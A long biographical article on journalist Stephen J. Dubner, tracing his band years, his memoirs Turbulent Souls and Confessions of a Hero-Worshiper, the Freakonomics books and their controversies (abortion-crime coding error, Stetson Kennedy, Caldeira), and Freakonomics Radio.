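# Stephen J. Dubner: magazine journalist, Freakonomics co-author and podcast host

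## Training, magazine journalism and early books, to 2003

Stephen J. Dubner (born August 26, 1963) is an American journalist, author and podcast host. With the economist Steven Levitt he wrote *Freakonomics* (2005) and its sequels, and since 2010 he has hosted *Freakonomics Radio*, a weekly podcast and public radio show. His career is interesting partly because he is not an economist. He came to economics as a magazine writer, after two books about his family and childhood, and he had settled on his way of working before he met Levitt.

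Dubner grew up on a farm in Duanesburg, near Albany, New York, the youngest of eight children. His parents both came from Jewish families in Brooklyn and had each converted to Roman Catholicism before they met. His father, a newspaperman, died when Dubner was ten. The following year *Highlights*, a children's magazine, printed his poem "The Possum", which a teacher had submitted without telling him. That story, like much of what follows about his twenties, comes from a long interview he gave Debbie Millman in September 2025 for her podcast, *Design Matters*. His own show, Freakonomics Radio, reran it a month later as *A Question-Asker Becomes a Question-Answerer* (2025). He was 62 and speaking from memory, and he is sometimes imprecise about dates.

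### Music and graduate school

Dubner studied communication at Appalachian State University in North Carolina and graduated in 1984. He played there in a rock band, The Right Profile, named after a Clash song. WNYC's biography, *Stephen J. Dubner*, credits him with starting the band, but he told Millman that Jeffrey Foster and Tim Fleming had already formed it when he joined as the piano player. He later took up guitar, and he and Foster each wrote dozens of songs while the band went from playing small clubs to opening for better-known acts. Clive Davis of Arista Records came to hear them at CBGB, the New York punk club, and Arista signed them.

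Foster's memories support the outline. In *Jeffrey Dean Foster*, he told Bogerd about a first show on the Appalachian State campus and a good deal of recording before and during the Arista contract, none of which came out as an album.

Dubner quit while the band was still making its first record. In *The Right Profile Lives Again (for About 15 Minutes)*, a post on his Freakonomics site, he wrote that he left about a year after the contract, but in 2025 he remembered a year and a half or two of writing and preparation. His explanation has also changed a little. *Super Freak*, a 2018 profile in Columbia Magazine, reports that he loved music but disliked tours and studios. He told Millman he had doubted that he wanted a life "where my main professional activity is drawing attention to myself", and compared his decision to his mother's, decades earlier, to give up a career in ballet. The two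 explanations are compatible, but Dubner is the only source for both.

By then he was living in New York City. He applied to Columbia University's Master of Fine Arts program in fiction, planning to write novels and teach college, though he later said he hadn't thought the plan through much. Students in the program discussed published authors such as Raymond Carver and Virginia Woolf in seminars, and one another's writing in workshops. Dubner estimates that four-fifths of the student writing tried to imitate what they read in the seminars. He has since said that he learned more from bad writing than from great writing, because great writing tempts beginners to copy it.

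For his thesis, Dubner began a novel about a man much like himself, raised by two Jews who had become Catholics. He wanted to fictionalize his parents' conversions but did not know what had happened, so he went to his mother, who had moved to Florida, and recorded an interview with her. He also planned to type up her oral history as a Christmas present for his brothers and sisters, since he had no money to buy any. This led him to interview others, including some of his father's estranged relatives, whom he had never known. "I kept wanting more facts, more information," he told Columbia Magazine, adding that he discovered he was good at getting stories out of people. He received his degree in 1990 and abandoned the novel.

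No one else has described the novel or the moment Dubner gave it up. The nearest thing to an independent witness is the writer Paul Elie, who met Dubner on the first day of graduate school and reviewed his memoir for Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, in March 1999. Elie remembered two young men from upstate New York who had been "messing around with music" and now meant to learn to write. He also remembered that Dubner was agitated by the question of what religion he belonged to, but he did not mention a thesis novel. Still, Dubner did interview his mother, since the later memoir depends on those interviews, and the sequence he describes is plausible.

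He also taught freshman English at Columbia for a year, in a course called Logic and Rhetoric. He enjoyed teaching but decided against it as a career. He told Millman that a great teacher has to be selfless, and that he could see himself resenting the class for taking him away from his own writing.

### New York magazine and The New York Times Magazine

Dubner worked as an editor and writer first at *New York* magazine and then at *The New York Times Magazine*. He was at *New York* sometime between his 1990 degree and the spring of 1996, when he was already working at the Times. He covered a number of Jewish stories at *New York*, according to an autumn 1998 interview in *The New York Jewish Week*. They led to work with Rabbi Simon Jacobson on a book of the teachings of Menachem Schneerson, the Lubavitcher Rebbe, who led one of the largest Hasidic movements. According to Commonweal, Dubner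 took the job just after the Times had hired him and wrote eighty thousand words in three months. This is presumably the book he has said he ghostwrote before publishing one under his own name.

Dubner places himself in the New York Times Magazine office on Good Friday 1996. In December 1998, *Duanesburg author digs up faith roots of his family tree*, in the Albany Catholic newspaper The Evangelist, gave his occupation as writer and editor for the magazine. By May 2003, a notice in the Los Angeles Times' *Hot Corner* column was calling him a former New York Times Magazine writer and editor. He told Millman that he stayed four or five years; the first two dates are a little over two and a half years apart. He had therefore already left the staff when the magazine published his profile of Levitt in August 2003.

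By Dubner's account, the only one on record, everyone groaned when he proposed a story related to the military academy at West Point at a pitch meeting in the late 1990s. He took this as evidence that his colleagues were prepared to ignore a large part of the American population. The episode bears on his later complaints about journalism.

In 1999 Dubner interviewed Ted Kaczynski, the mail bomber known as the Unabomber, in prison. His article for Time, *I Don't Want To Live Long*, presents their conversation alongside Kaczynski's unpublished manuscript, *Truth Versus Lies*, and the views of his brother David, who had turned him in. Kaczynski held that David had betrayed him twice, first by going to the FBI and then by pleading mental illness on his behalf to save him from execution, which condemned him to a life in prison that he thought worse than death. Dubner asked him what he would have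 done in David's place. The question shifts the article's focus from the bombings to a family broken over a matter of principle, which was also the subject of the memoir Dubner had published the year before. He returned to the material in April 2013, after the Boston Marathon bombing, in a radio segment, WNYC's *Freakonomics* (2013).

"Life Is a Contact Sport" is a lighter article about the four-day symposium that the National Football League held for its newly drafted players in the summer of 2002, at a resort north of San Diego. The league wanted to teach young men who had suddenly become rich to make fewer bad choices. In a passage that appears in Isegoria's *Life Is a Contact Sport* (2005), a blog post about the article, Dubner lists the rules: a $10,000 fine for staying away, no guests, no alcohol, no leaving without permission, no cellphones, bandannas or sunglasses. He uses the list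 to show how worried the league was. Some of his magazine work also appeared in the anthologies *The Best American Sports Writing* and *The Best American Crime Writing*.

### "Choosing My Religion" and *Turbulent Souls*

Dubner made his name at the Times with "Choosing My Religion", the magazine's cover story of March 31, 1996. It told how his parents had left Judaism and how he had returned to it. He presented his story as one of many, noting that a good number of people his age were leaving their childhood faith and choosing another as adults.

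According to JTA, Dubner then heard from readers who included many of his father's relatives and childhood friends, and they helped him piece together a family history that his father's early death had kept him from learning. On Good Friday, Cardinal John O'Connor, the Archbishop of New York, read an excerpt aloud at St. Patrick's Cathedral. He read the part about Dubner's mother becoming a Catholic but left out the part about Dubner becoming a Jew, a choice Dubner thought perfectly sensible.

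The book followed in November 1998 as *Turbulent Souls: A Catholic Son's Return to His Jewish Family*, and the publisher reissued it in 2006 under the article's title. It opens with Dubner's parents, who were born Jewish and converted to Catholicism. Florence Greenglass, a dancer, came to the faith through her ballet teacher. Solomon Dubner converted while serving in the Army during the Second World War. When Solomon's father found a rosary in his son's pocket, he sat shiva, the Jewish mourning ritual, for him and never spoke his name again. The couple took the names Veronica and Paul, raised their children on Catholic Worker farming principles and did not allow questions about the family's Jewish past. Dubner grew up without knowing his grandparents' names, or that his mother was a first cousin of Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 for conspiring to pass atomic secrets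 to the Soviet Union. The rest of the memoir follows his inquiry into this history and his own turn to Judaism. He calls it a return because Jewish law already counted him as a Jew through his Jewish-born mother. He told Millman that a formal conversion would have been "a kind of slap in the face to Judaism".

He researched the book as a reporter would, recording his mother at length, tracking down lost relatives with a notebook and a tape recorder, and traveling to Poland to fill in the family tree. His mother believed that by leaving the Church he had shut himself out of the heaven where she expected to find her family again. Dubner wrote to Cardinal O'Connor to ask for an hour of his time, and taped their meeting with his consent. O'Connor cited the Second Vatican Council's teaching on the primacy of an informed conscience and said that someone who has studied and prayed, and believes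 that God wants him to be a Jew, should follow that belief. Dubner typed up the transcript and mailed it to his mother. He dates the repair of their relationship from that transcript, and was already saying so in interviews in 1998.

Dubner's method depended on having someone to record, which limited what he could learn about his father. JTA remarked that his account of his mother's conversion is clear, while his father's conversion remains a puzzle. Dubner guessed that his father "fell in love" with a religion that soothed his wounds, but acknowledged that he would never know.

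Reviewers liked *Turbulent Souls*. Kirkus Reviews called it deeply affecting and credited Dubner with writing about his own choice without sounding triumphant. Publishers Weekly (1998) praised the storytelling, and a short review in Time's *Books* pages admired how he handled the comedy and pain of a father who would break into "My Yiddishe Mama" between rosaries. Jonathan Wilson, in a *New York Times* review quoted by Compelling Jewish Stories (2011), hoped that Dubner would stay unsettled enough to write more. The memoir was a finalist for the Koret Jewish Book Award.

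Critics objected to what Dubner had left unexamined. David Klinghoffer, himself a convert to Judaism, accused him in *Slate* of indifference to whether a religion is true. Dubner raises a similar worry in the book, asking whether he had set out on "a glorified search for my roots". Elie, who had watched some of the search at first hand, rejected the charge in *Commonweal*. But he complained that Dubner, who had a drama teacher, a rabbi and a circle of friends to introduce him to Judaism, never looked for a comparable guide to Catholicism, which he knew only through his mother's piety and his father's death. Elie wished the cardinal had pressed him on how well he had informed his conscience about the faith he was leaving. This is the more damaging criticism for a book built on interviews, because it implies that Dubner reported one side more thoroughly than the other. It also comes from a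 friend who otherwise called the memoir wise and moving.

### *Confessions of a Hero-Worshiper*

Dubner's second book, *Confessions of a Hero Worshiper*, published in January 2003, grew out of his childhood admiration for the football player Franco Harris. On December 23, 1972, Harris caught a deflected pass just before it hit the ground and ran it in for the Pittsburgh Steelers' winning touchdown, a play that fans call the Immaculate Reception. Dubner was nine, and his father was ill and would die within the year. (The Kirkus Reviews review of the book gives Dubner's age when his father died as 13, which is inconsistent with these dates.) Dubner dreamed about Harris every night for a couple of years and signed his schoolwork "Franco Dubner".

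Decades later he saw Harris on the cover of *Black Enterprise* at a Times Square newsstand and had the idea for a book about what happens to athletes after they retire. Dubner told Millman that he was in his late twenties or early thirties at the time. *Francophile*, a 2003 review in Sports Illustrated, gives Harris's age when they met as 49. Harris was born in 1950, so Dubner must have been about 35.

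Harris picked Dubner up at the Pittsburgh airport, and they spent roughly a day and a half together. Dubner proposed to follow him around and write down everything that happened. Harris, who owned a company that made vitamin-fortified doughnuts, asked Dubner whether he could sell. After that, Harris kept agreeing to interviews and canceling them. By Dubner's account, Harris once left town without telling him after Dubner had driven down with his files and taken a motel room for ten days. Dubner instead phoned anyone who had known Harris. He also made the failed pursuit, and his reasons for persisting, the subject of the book.

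Critics disagreed about *Confessions of a Hero Worshiper*. The Publishers Weekly reviewer praised the prose as elegant and honest but found the account "somewhat disjointed" and short of material without Harris's help, and suspected that a chapter bringing in the historian Thomas Carlyle was there to fill space. Kirkus Reviews thought the book succeeded as a psychological memoir because, although the search comes to little, Dubner realizes that he was trying to know Harris as he had not been able to know his father. The Los Angeles Times thought the best parts were the stories Dubner had gathered by phone from other people, which suggests that the reporting held up better than the introspection.

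Sports Illustrated's reviewer was scathing, and thought that a grown man should have outgrown such hero worship and that anyone in Harris's position would have kept his distance. The review also raises a fair question about Dubner's candor. It describes his first letter as fawning and vague about the book, and notes that he hid his adoration from Harris. Dubner maintains that he explained the project plainly once they met. Both accounts may be true, but either way Harris had agreed to less than the book eventually contained.

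In 2022 Harris's circle invited Dubner to a party for the play's fiftieth anniversary, then withdrew the invitation. Dubner believes this was because some of them felt he had given Harris short shrift. "I'm not sure they're wrong," he told Millman. Harris died a few days before the celebration, and Dubner still went to the game with his son. *Confessions* was Dubner's last book before *Freakonomics* changed his career, and the only book he has written without Levitt since then is a children's book, *The Boy With Two Belly Buttons* (2007).

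## The Freakonomics books with Steven Levitt

### The profile and the partnership

In 2003 Dubner was writing a book about the psychology of money when *The New York Times Magazine* asked him to profile the economist Steven Levitt. Levitt, then 36, taught at the University of Chicago and had recently won the John Bates Clark Medal, a prize for the best American economist under 40. According to the *Freakonomics Radio* program page of WFDD, a North Carolina public radio station, Dubner did not want to interrupt his book and Levitt did not want a journalist following him around. Levitt agreed because his mother loved the magazine.

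Dubner told Columbia Magazine that he went to Chicago expecting to spend three hours with Levitt and stayed three days. He called his wife from the hotel to say he had no idea whether anyone would care about sumo wrestling and baby names, but he was enjoying himself.

The magazine published Dubner's *The Probability That a Real-Estate Agent Is Cheating You* (2003) on August 3. It opens with Levitt at a traffic light in an aging Chevrolet, noticing that a homeless man has better headphones than he does. Dubner then presents Levitt's papers more or less as detective stories. In one, Levitt looked for Chicago schoolteachers who had altered their pupils' test answers. He searched for improbable strings of identical answers and for gains that vanished the following year. Dubner also wrote about the death of Levitt's one-year-old son. Levitt noticed how common pool drownings were among the other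 bereaved parents he met afterwards, which led him to compare the risk to children from pools with the risk from guns.

The portrait is admiring, but Dubner included some criticism of Levitt. Daniel Hamermesh, a labor economist at the University of Texas, said he couldn't find anything wrong with Levitt's paper on abortion and crime but didn't believe a word of it. Dubner ended the article by writing that teachers, criminals and real-estate agents may lie, "But numbers don't."

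Publishers began asking Levitt for a book, and he called Dubner for advice. Dubner recommended his own agent, Suzanne Gluck. People were also telling Dubner to write a book about Levitt, but he didn't want to because he had just written a profile of him. Gluck suggested that the two write one together. Dubner told Millman that neither of them would have had the idea "in a million years". The book about money never came out.

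In Publishers Weekly's *The Freaking Point* (2005), Levitt said that he wasn't a very good writer and had generally disliked popular books about academic ideas until someone gave him Malcolm Gladwell's *The Tipping Point*. He thought he could produce something as good with Dubner but not alone. Levitt supplied the research, most of which he had done with other academics, and Dubner supplied the prose and much of the reporting.

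Dubner hesitated because, he said, he was the journalist and Levitt was the subject. He had written the profile as an outsider, but as co-author he had a financial interest in Levitt's reputation. The first edition of *Freakonomics* still placed passages from the profile between its chapters.

### How the method works: the real-estate agent

In the books, Dubner and Levitt look for the incentives behind people's behavior, meaning anything that makes a person more or less likely to do something, and then for data that would show their effect. The real-estate agent is probably the clearest example.

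Levitt had taken up renovating and selling old houses in Oak Park, outside Chicago. When he negotiated to buy one, the seller's agent often hinted that he should bid low, even though the agent worked for the seller and earned a percentage of the price.

The explanation is in how little of that percentage the agent keeps. In *Freakonomics*, subtitled *A Rogue Economist Explores the Hidden Side of Everything*, Levitt and Dubner imagine a house that sells for $300,000 with a 6 percent commission. The seller's agent and the buyer's agent split the $18,000 equally, and each then gives half of her share to her agency. The seller's agent is left with 1.5 percent, or $4,500. Suppose that with more advertising and patience she could have sold the house for $310,000:

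| Who receives the money | Sale at $300,000 | Sale at $310,000 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller (94%) | $282,000 | $291,400 | $9,400 |
| Seller's agent (1.5%) | $4,500 | $4,650 | $150 |
| Buyer's agent and both agencies (4.5%) | $13,500 | $13,950 | $450 |

The seller would gladly wait a week or two for another $9,400, but the agent would have to do extra work and pay for extra ads to earn another $150. Dubner explained this without Levitt's help in a podcast for The Real Deal, a real-estate publication, where he applied the same calculation to a million-dollar apartment that attracts a full-price offer on its first day.

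To find out whether agents act on this motive, Levitt needed to compare how they treat clients with how they treat themselves. He could do this because agents also sell their own houses, and property sales are public record. Levitt and another Chicago economist, Chad Syverson, used records of about 98,000 sales in the Chicago suburbs. According to NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, agents owned roughly 3,300 of these homes.

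Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that real-estate agents kept their own homes on the market 9.5 days longer than comparable houses and sold them for 3.7 percent more, or about $11,000 on a $300,000 house. Earlier estimates of the price gap were smaller. Dubner's profile gave 2 percent, based on about 50,000 sales, and the book gave "3-plus percent". All three put the delay at around ten days.

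The comparison controls for location, condition and other recorded features of a house. Agents may still own houses that are better in ways the records miss, or they may be more patient sellers. But Levitt and Syverson also found a larger gap where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients, which their theory predicts and patience alone would not explain.

The book makes a stronger claim than the paper. In an excerpt on BookBrowse, Levitt and Dubner write that when an agent sells your house, "she pushes you to take the first decent offer that comes along." Sales records contain prices and dates but no conversations, so the pushing is an inference. It is reasonable given those records, the commission and what Levitt had heard as a buyer, but Dubner's prose presents it as something observed.

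### Four books and a film

William Morrow published *Freakonomics* on April 12, 2005. Besides teachers and real-estate agents, it covers sumo wrestlers, the finances of a crack gang, parenting and baby names. A sumo wrestler needs eight wins in a fifteen-bout tournament to be safe from demotion. In the final bout, a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses should have had slightly less than an even chance against an opponent who already had eight wins, but he won about 80 percent of the time. Levitt concluded that some opponents were losing on purpose.

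The manuscript had no unifying theme and, for a long time, no title. Levitt's sister Linda, who had worked in publishing and advertising, drew up a list of about 200 possible titles, including *Freakonomics*. Levitt and Dubner burst out laughing when they saw it. The publisher refused it at first, so they kept sending alternatives, some deliberately bad. Dubner remembers "E-Ray Vision" as the worst.

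*Freakonomics* entered the *New York Times* bestseller list at number two and stayed on the list for more than two years, according to Levitt's page at the University of Chicago. William Morrow had sent advance copies to bloggers, which few publishers were doing in 2005, and Dubner thinks word of mouth also contributed much to sales. The book had sold more than four million copies by 2009. Columbia Magazine reported total sales of over seven million for the first three books as of 2017. WFDD gives the same figure for the first two alone, without a date, so seven million is best treated as a rough total.

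*SuperFreakonomics* followed in 2009, with chapters on prostitution, terrorism and global warming. *Think Like a Freak* (2014) is closer to a manual, in which Levitt and Dubner try to teach their way of approaching problems. *When to Rob a Bank* (2015) is a selection of posts from the blog they had started in 2005. The last two books depend much less on Levitt's academic papers than the first.

In 2010 several directors, including Alex Gibney and Morgan Spurlock, adapted *Freakonomics* as a documentary in separate segments. Dubner and Levitt appeared in it but were not its filmmakers. Strangers began to recognize Dubner in airports. He disliked this enough to cut his hair short, grow a long beard and stop appearing as a guest on television.

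### Abortion and crime

The most disputed chapter of *Freakonomics* presents a theory that Levitt had published in 2001 with John Donohue, a legal scholar and economist. They attributed about half of the sharp fall in American crime in the 1990s to the legalization of abortion two decades earlier, and proposed two mechanisms. The first is that abortion makes the next generation smaller, so there are fewer young people to commit crimes. The second, a controversial one that economists call a selection effect, is that abortion allows women to avoid having children they don't want or can't care for, and that unwanted children are more likely to become criminals.

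The last test in the 2001 paper compared people of different ages who lived in the same state in the same year. In simplified form, the equation was:

log(arrests) = β × (abortion rate before birth) + state-age effects + age-year effects + state-year effects + error

A negative β means age groups conceived when abortion was more common had fewer arrests. The state-year effects remove anything that affected everyone in a state at a given time, such as a recession or a new policing strategy.

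Christopher Foote, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, and his research assistant Christopher Goetz found that Donohue and Levitt had described the state-year effects in the text but left them out of the computer code. Foote and Goetz circulated their criticism in late 2005, a few months after *Freakonomics* appeared, and published a revised version, *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime*, in 2008. When they restored the missing terms, the estimates for both violent and property crime fell by more than half. They also objected that Donohue and Levitt had used total arrests instead of arrests per person. A selection effect concerns how likely each person is to commit a crime, so it has to be tested per person. With both changes, the estimates fell essentially to zero.

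Donohue and Levitt (2006), in *Measurement Error, Legalized Abortion, and the Decline in Crime*, admitted the omission "with great embarrassment". Correcting it reduced their coefficient for violent crime from −0.028 to −0.013, still statistically significant. They pointed out that this analysis was only one of six kinds of evidence in the original paper, and blamed the disappearance of the per-person result on poor abortion data. Their figures recorded where an abortion took place, not where the woman lived. More than a third of Americans aged 15 to 24 had also moved out of the state where they were born.

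Errors like these matter more as a researcher adds controls, because the controls remove much of the real variation and leave the noise. Donohue and Levitt showed this with two counts of abortions, whose correlation fell from 0.849 in the raw data to 0.396 after all the controls. They reported that the evidence was as strong as before or stronger when they used a more careful measure of abortion, and they maintained this position in their published reply of 2008.

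Foote and Goetz also tried the improved data. The estimate for violent crime recovered to −0.021 but was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for related errors within each state. The estimate for property crime was slightly above zero. They also found that abortion rates and crime rates were already correlated across states before 1985, when the first children born after legalization were too young to have affected crime. This seriously weakens the broader comparisons between states, because it suggests that high-abortion and low-abortion states differed in other ways that affected crime. Ted Joyce, an economist whom Dubner had quoted as a critic in 2003, reanalyzed the data in *Further Tests of Abortion and Crime* and likewise found effects that were small and insignificant or had the wrong sign.

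Donohue and Levitt later ran a stronger test of their claim, using data that did not exist when they wrote their 2001 paper. That paper predicted that legalized abortion would continue to reduce crime by about 1 percent a year for two decades. They estimated that it reduced crime by 17.5 percent between 1998 and 2014, close to their prediction. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Abortion crime controversy update* (2024), quotes their concession that "reasonable people could disagree" about how convincing their first paper was.

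The successful prediction makes it unlikely that the original result was an accident of the data, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. If high-abortion states differed from the others in some lasting way that also reduced crime, the pattern could have continued for that reason. The theory remains plausible but contested.

Donohue and Levitt made the coding error, and Dubner could hardly have found it by reading their paper. But he shares responsibility for how confidently the book presents the theory, and he has not become more cautious. In a November 2025 interview, WNYC's *20 Years of Freakonomics*, he told Brian Lehrer that the argument "holds up well". He cited evidence from the five states that legalized abortion before *Roe v. Wade*, which is separate from the test with the coding error, and did not mention Foote and Goetz. He also said that no one should support or oppose abortion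 as a way of reducing crime.

### Stetson Kennedy and Ken Caldeira

Two other disputes concern Dubner's own journalism more directly. *Freakonomics* originally celebrated Stetson Kennedy, a Florida writer who said he had infiltrated the Ku Klux Klan in the 1940s and used its secrets to ridicule it. Levitt, Dubner and the Harvard economist Roland Fryer had visited Kennedy, and his story had appeared in his own books and in books by others. After publication, one of Kennedy's former collaborators directed Levitt and Dubner to an archive that Dubner hadn't known about. The documents persuaded Dubner that Kennedy had exaggerated his part and taken credit for someone else's undercover work.

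Dubner flew back to Florida and confronted Kennedy, who did not admit it. Dubner and Levitt then told the story in their *New York Times Magazine* column in January 2006 and rewrote the passage for later editions. The correction was prompt and very public, but the mistake was a basic one for a reporter, since the other books seem to have repeated Kennedy's account without testing it. Dubner told Millman it was his biggest regret about the book, partly because he had made a hero of Kennedy, who really had done courageous work, and then had to undo it.

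The second dispute was over the climate chapter of *SuperFreakonomics*. Levitt and Dubner argued that cutting carbon emissions would be slow and expensive, and that it might be cheaper to cool the planet directly. They described a proposal to pump sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere through a long hose, imitating the cooling effect of a large volcanic eruption. Critics accused them of playing down the dangers of carbon dioxide and making an untested technology sound nearly ready. Levitt and Dubner replied that they did not deny global warming and were asking which remedy would work soonest.

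One of their main sources was Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist at the Carnegie Institution for Science. They wrote that he had concluded from his research that carbon dioxide was "not the right villain". Caldeira objected that he had never said this and did not believe it. He studied ways of cooling the planet as a possible emergency measure, and he wanted deep cuts in emissions. Dubner replied on the Freakonomics blog that he had sent Caldeira the draft before publication. Caldeira confirmed this and said he had missed the sentence because he had not read the draft carefully enough before approving it. He thought everyone had acted in good faith.

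That shows Dubner didn't hide the chapter from Caldeira, but it doesn't excuse the sentence. Levitt and Dubner were summarizing Caldeira's view in their own words, not misquoting him, and their summary supported their argument. Dubner had interviewed Caldeira and was in a position to know better.

### Gelman and Fung

The statisticians Andrew Gelman, who teaches at Columbia, and Kaiser Fung made a broader criticism in "Freakonomics: What Went Wrong?" (*American Scientist*, 2012). They argued that the first book had been fairly solid because it drew on Levitt's own peer-reviewed research. As the franchise grew, they thought, Levitt and Dubner had to produce material faster and relied too readily on the work of Levitt's friends and colleagues.

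One of their examples was a 2005 column in *Slate*, in which Levitt and Dubner promoted a theory by the economist Emily Oster. Some Asian countries have far fewer women than expected, and most researchers blamed a preference for sons. Oster proposed that hepatitis B, which seemed to make parents more likely to have boys, explained much of the gap. Better data later contradicted her, and she withdrew the conclusion in 2008.

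Dubner published a long reply, "Freakonomics: What Went Right?", on the Freakonomics site. He rejected the charge of carelessness and pointed out that he and Levitt had told their readers about Oster's change of mind. This is a fair defense of their honesty. But Gelman and Fung's main complaint was that Dubner and Levitt had not examined the theory closely enough before promoting it, and a correction three years later does not answer that. The criticism applies to both men. Levitt was the one qualified to judge a colleague's statistics, but a journalist can ask other experts in the field, as Dubner had for the 2003 profile.

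### The 2025 anniversary edition

A twentieth-anniversary edition of *Freakonomics* came out on November 11, 2025. The text is essentially the original, with a new foreword of about two pages that Dubner said took him six months to write. He discussed the book with Geoff Bennett, co-anchor of PBS News, at Sixth & I, a synagogue and arts venue in Washington. Tribester's *Stephen Dubner*, an event listing, gives the date as November 2. Sixth & I (2025) released the recording as a podcast on November 24.

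Two days later a caller to Lehrer's program asked Dubner which of his stories he would most like to revisit. He couldn't name one, although he had told Millman about Kennedy only two months before. He said instead that he had absorbed a strong faith in free markets from Levitt and other Chicago economists, but that over the past five years or so he had come to think the flaws of free markets were much more serious than he had supposed. He still considers free-market capitalism probably the best system people have tried.

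His main example was private equity firms, which buy up small businesses such as car washes and veterinary practices. By his figures, their share of corporate equity has grown from 4 or 5 percent to about 20 percent in 15 or 20 years. Lehrer asked whether his doubts extended to economics as a field, which the new foreword calls "both incredibly important and somewhat impotent". Dubner stood by that description and pointed to American trade with China. Economists had expected factory workers who lost their jobs to retrain for better ones, but he said this "just didn't happen".

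## Freakonomics Radio and the podcast network

### A show he controlled

Dubner started Freakonomics Radio in 2010, after he and Levitt finished *SuperFreakonomics*. He had promoted the books on other people's radio and television programs and disliked being a guest because he had so little control. In Keohane's *Stephen Dubner Talks ‘Freakonomics’* (2017), an interview for *Entrepreneur* magazine, he said he had thought "it might be nice to actually have a show that could be mine". His model was the broadcaster Tavis Smiley, who had built a group of programs around his own ideas. Dubner hired a producer and made a few episodes for fun, and the show gradually became his main job.

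Levitt has often been a guest, but Dubner told Columbia Magazine that the podcast is "really my project" and that Levitt "does it as a favor to me". When one of them proposes a new Freakonomics venture, the other either joins in or wishes him luck. Levitt wrote an economics textbook and started a consulting firm under this informal arrangement.

Dubner found books slow, and a podcast let him cover far more subjects. By the spring of 2018 the show had 314 episodes, on topics such as sleep, restaurant tipping, boycotts and what could be learned about the gender pay gap from Uber's data. Most of these topics did not come from the books. The show depends mainly on research by people other than Levitt, so Gelman and Fung's complaint about the later Freakonomics work could also apply to it.

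### "The Upside of Quitting"

An episode usually starts with a question. Dubner interviews researchers and people with first-hand experience, then narrates a script that links excerpts from the interviews. He told Saltonstall (2026), in *Why The Creator of ‘Freakonomics’ Launched a New Show*, that he had done 99 percent of the interviews remotely, from a home studio, since long before the pandemic. This is more efficient because neither he nor the guest has to travel. In editing, he and his producers may rearrange material into a more sensible order. The show's website provides transcripts, show notes and links to research.

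"The Upside of Quitting", from 2011, is one of Freakonomics Radio's best-known episodes. Dubner begins by urging listeners to think about quitting a job, a relationship or a stale project. He then explains two terms from economics. A sunk cost is the time, money or effort someone has already put into something, which makes it hard to abandon. An opportunity cost is what that person gives up by not spending the next hour or dollar on something else. He argues that people are so keen to persevere that they "underestimate the upside of quitting".

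His first guest is a woman he calls Allie, who at 25 had a programming job in Texas that paid $60,000 to $70,000 a year. She left it to become a high-end escort, which paid about four times as much for fewer hours. Dubner asks about the money, the hours and whether the new work was unpleasant before he asks what it was. He concedes that this may be the wrong way to start. The next guest is Robert Reich, who resigned as Secretary of Labor to spend more time with his teenage sons and found that they mostly wanted to go out with their friends. Dubner also calls himself a serial quitter, having left the Times, a rock band and a religion.

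This part of the episode draws mainly on research by Sudhir Venkatesh, the sociologist whose work on a crack gang appeared in *Freakonomics*, and Justin Humphries, a former minor-league baseball player who had taken Venkatesh's class at Columbia. They followed a sample of the Americans drafted by major-league teams in 2001. Ten years after entering the game, players were earning about 40 percent less on average than people from similar circumstances who had chosen a regular career. The typical player made $20,000 to $24,000 a year. Venkatesh also visited Noah Hall, who at 34 was in his sixteenth season and said he tried to ignore the writing on the wall. Hall's wife said she had wanted to tell him to stop "all the time" and that they had fought over it.

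This is the format at its best, because the figures show how much a player may lose by pursuing baseball and the Halls make it easy to understand why he would keep going anyway.

But the 40 percent gap is weaker support for the thesis than it sounds. Venkatesh compared people who went into professional baseball with people who never did, so he measured what people lose by starting. He would have needed to compare players who quit with similar players who stayed to learn whether quitting would help someone in his eighth season.

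The evidence from Carsten Wrosch, a psychologist at Concordia University in Montreal, raises a similar difficulty. Dubner introduces him as having evidence that quitting is good for you, physically and psychologically. Wrosch and a colleague had studied 90 adolescents, and he reports that people who can let go of unattainable goals have fewer symptoms of depression and less inflammation. But being less depressed may also make it easier to let go. Dubner asks how anyone is supposed to know when to quit. Wrosch replies that there is no general answer and that people can quit too early as well as too late, which usefully limits Dubner's own argument.

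Dubner's interviewing style probably makes gaps of this kind more likely. He told Millman about talking to a Kentucky horse trader and a retired jockey for a 2025 series on the horse market. He knew very little about horses and could offer his guests only an audience and real curiosity, and he finds that most people respond to curiosity by doing their best to help him. This approach is good for getting people to explain work they know thoroughly but less reliable for checking a finding, since a host who is learning the subject from his guest may not notice what the guest has left out. Listeners can follow the links and read the research, but the transcript covers only the finished program, so they can't learn much from it about what the producers cut.

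### Kidney donors

"Make Me a Match", from June 2015, suited the format better, because its main guest explained a system he had helped to build. Al Roth, a Stanford economist and Nobel laureate, works on market design, the study of how to match people when money alone can't do it. Kidney exchange is his best-known example. A woman who wants to give her husband a kidney may have the wrong blood or tissue type. If another couple has the same problem, each donor may be able to give to the other's partner. Someone willing to donate to a stranger, known as a non-directed donor, can start a longer chain. The first kidney goes to a patient whose own donor then gives to a patient in another pair, and so on.

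Ned Brooks heard the episode and became a non-directed kidney donor. Living Donors Online's *A Freakonomics listener was inspired to become a non-directed kidney donor* reproduces Roth's description of the 2016 follow-up, in which Dubner interviewed Brooks and the woman who had received his kidney, and introduced them to each other. The follow-up, "Ask Not What Your Podcast Can Do for You", was also an appeal for financial donations. Freakonomics Radio's *Donor to Donor* describes it as asking why anyone should pay a public radio station for a show they can hear for free.

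Brooks later founded an organization that supports kidney donors. In May 2023 Dubner combined the 2015 episode with part of the follow-up and updated the facts and figures, as Roth (2023) noted in his blog post *Freakonomics replay and update on kidney exchange and organ donation*. The show labels such reruns "Update".

Another listener wrote to Roth seven weeks after her own kidney donation, and Roth (2018) published her letter. She had wanted to donate as soon as she heard the first episode. She offered a kidney to her wife's cousin, but he found another match. Then she heard the follow-up. "Stephen Dubner was crying... I was crying", she wrote, and she called the Mayo Clinic the next morning. A false positive test for Valley fever, a fungal infection, and then her wedding delayed her. Meanwhile, a coworker of her wife's turned out to need a kidney. He and the listener entered the exchange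 as a pair, so he received a kidney from another donor and she gave hers to a stranger in Minnesota.

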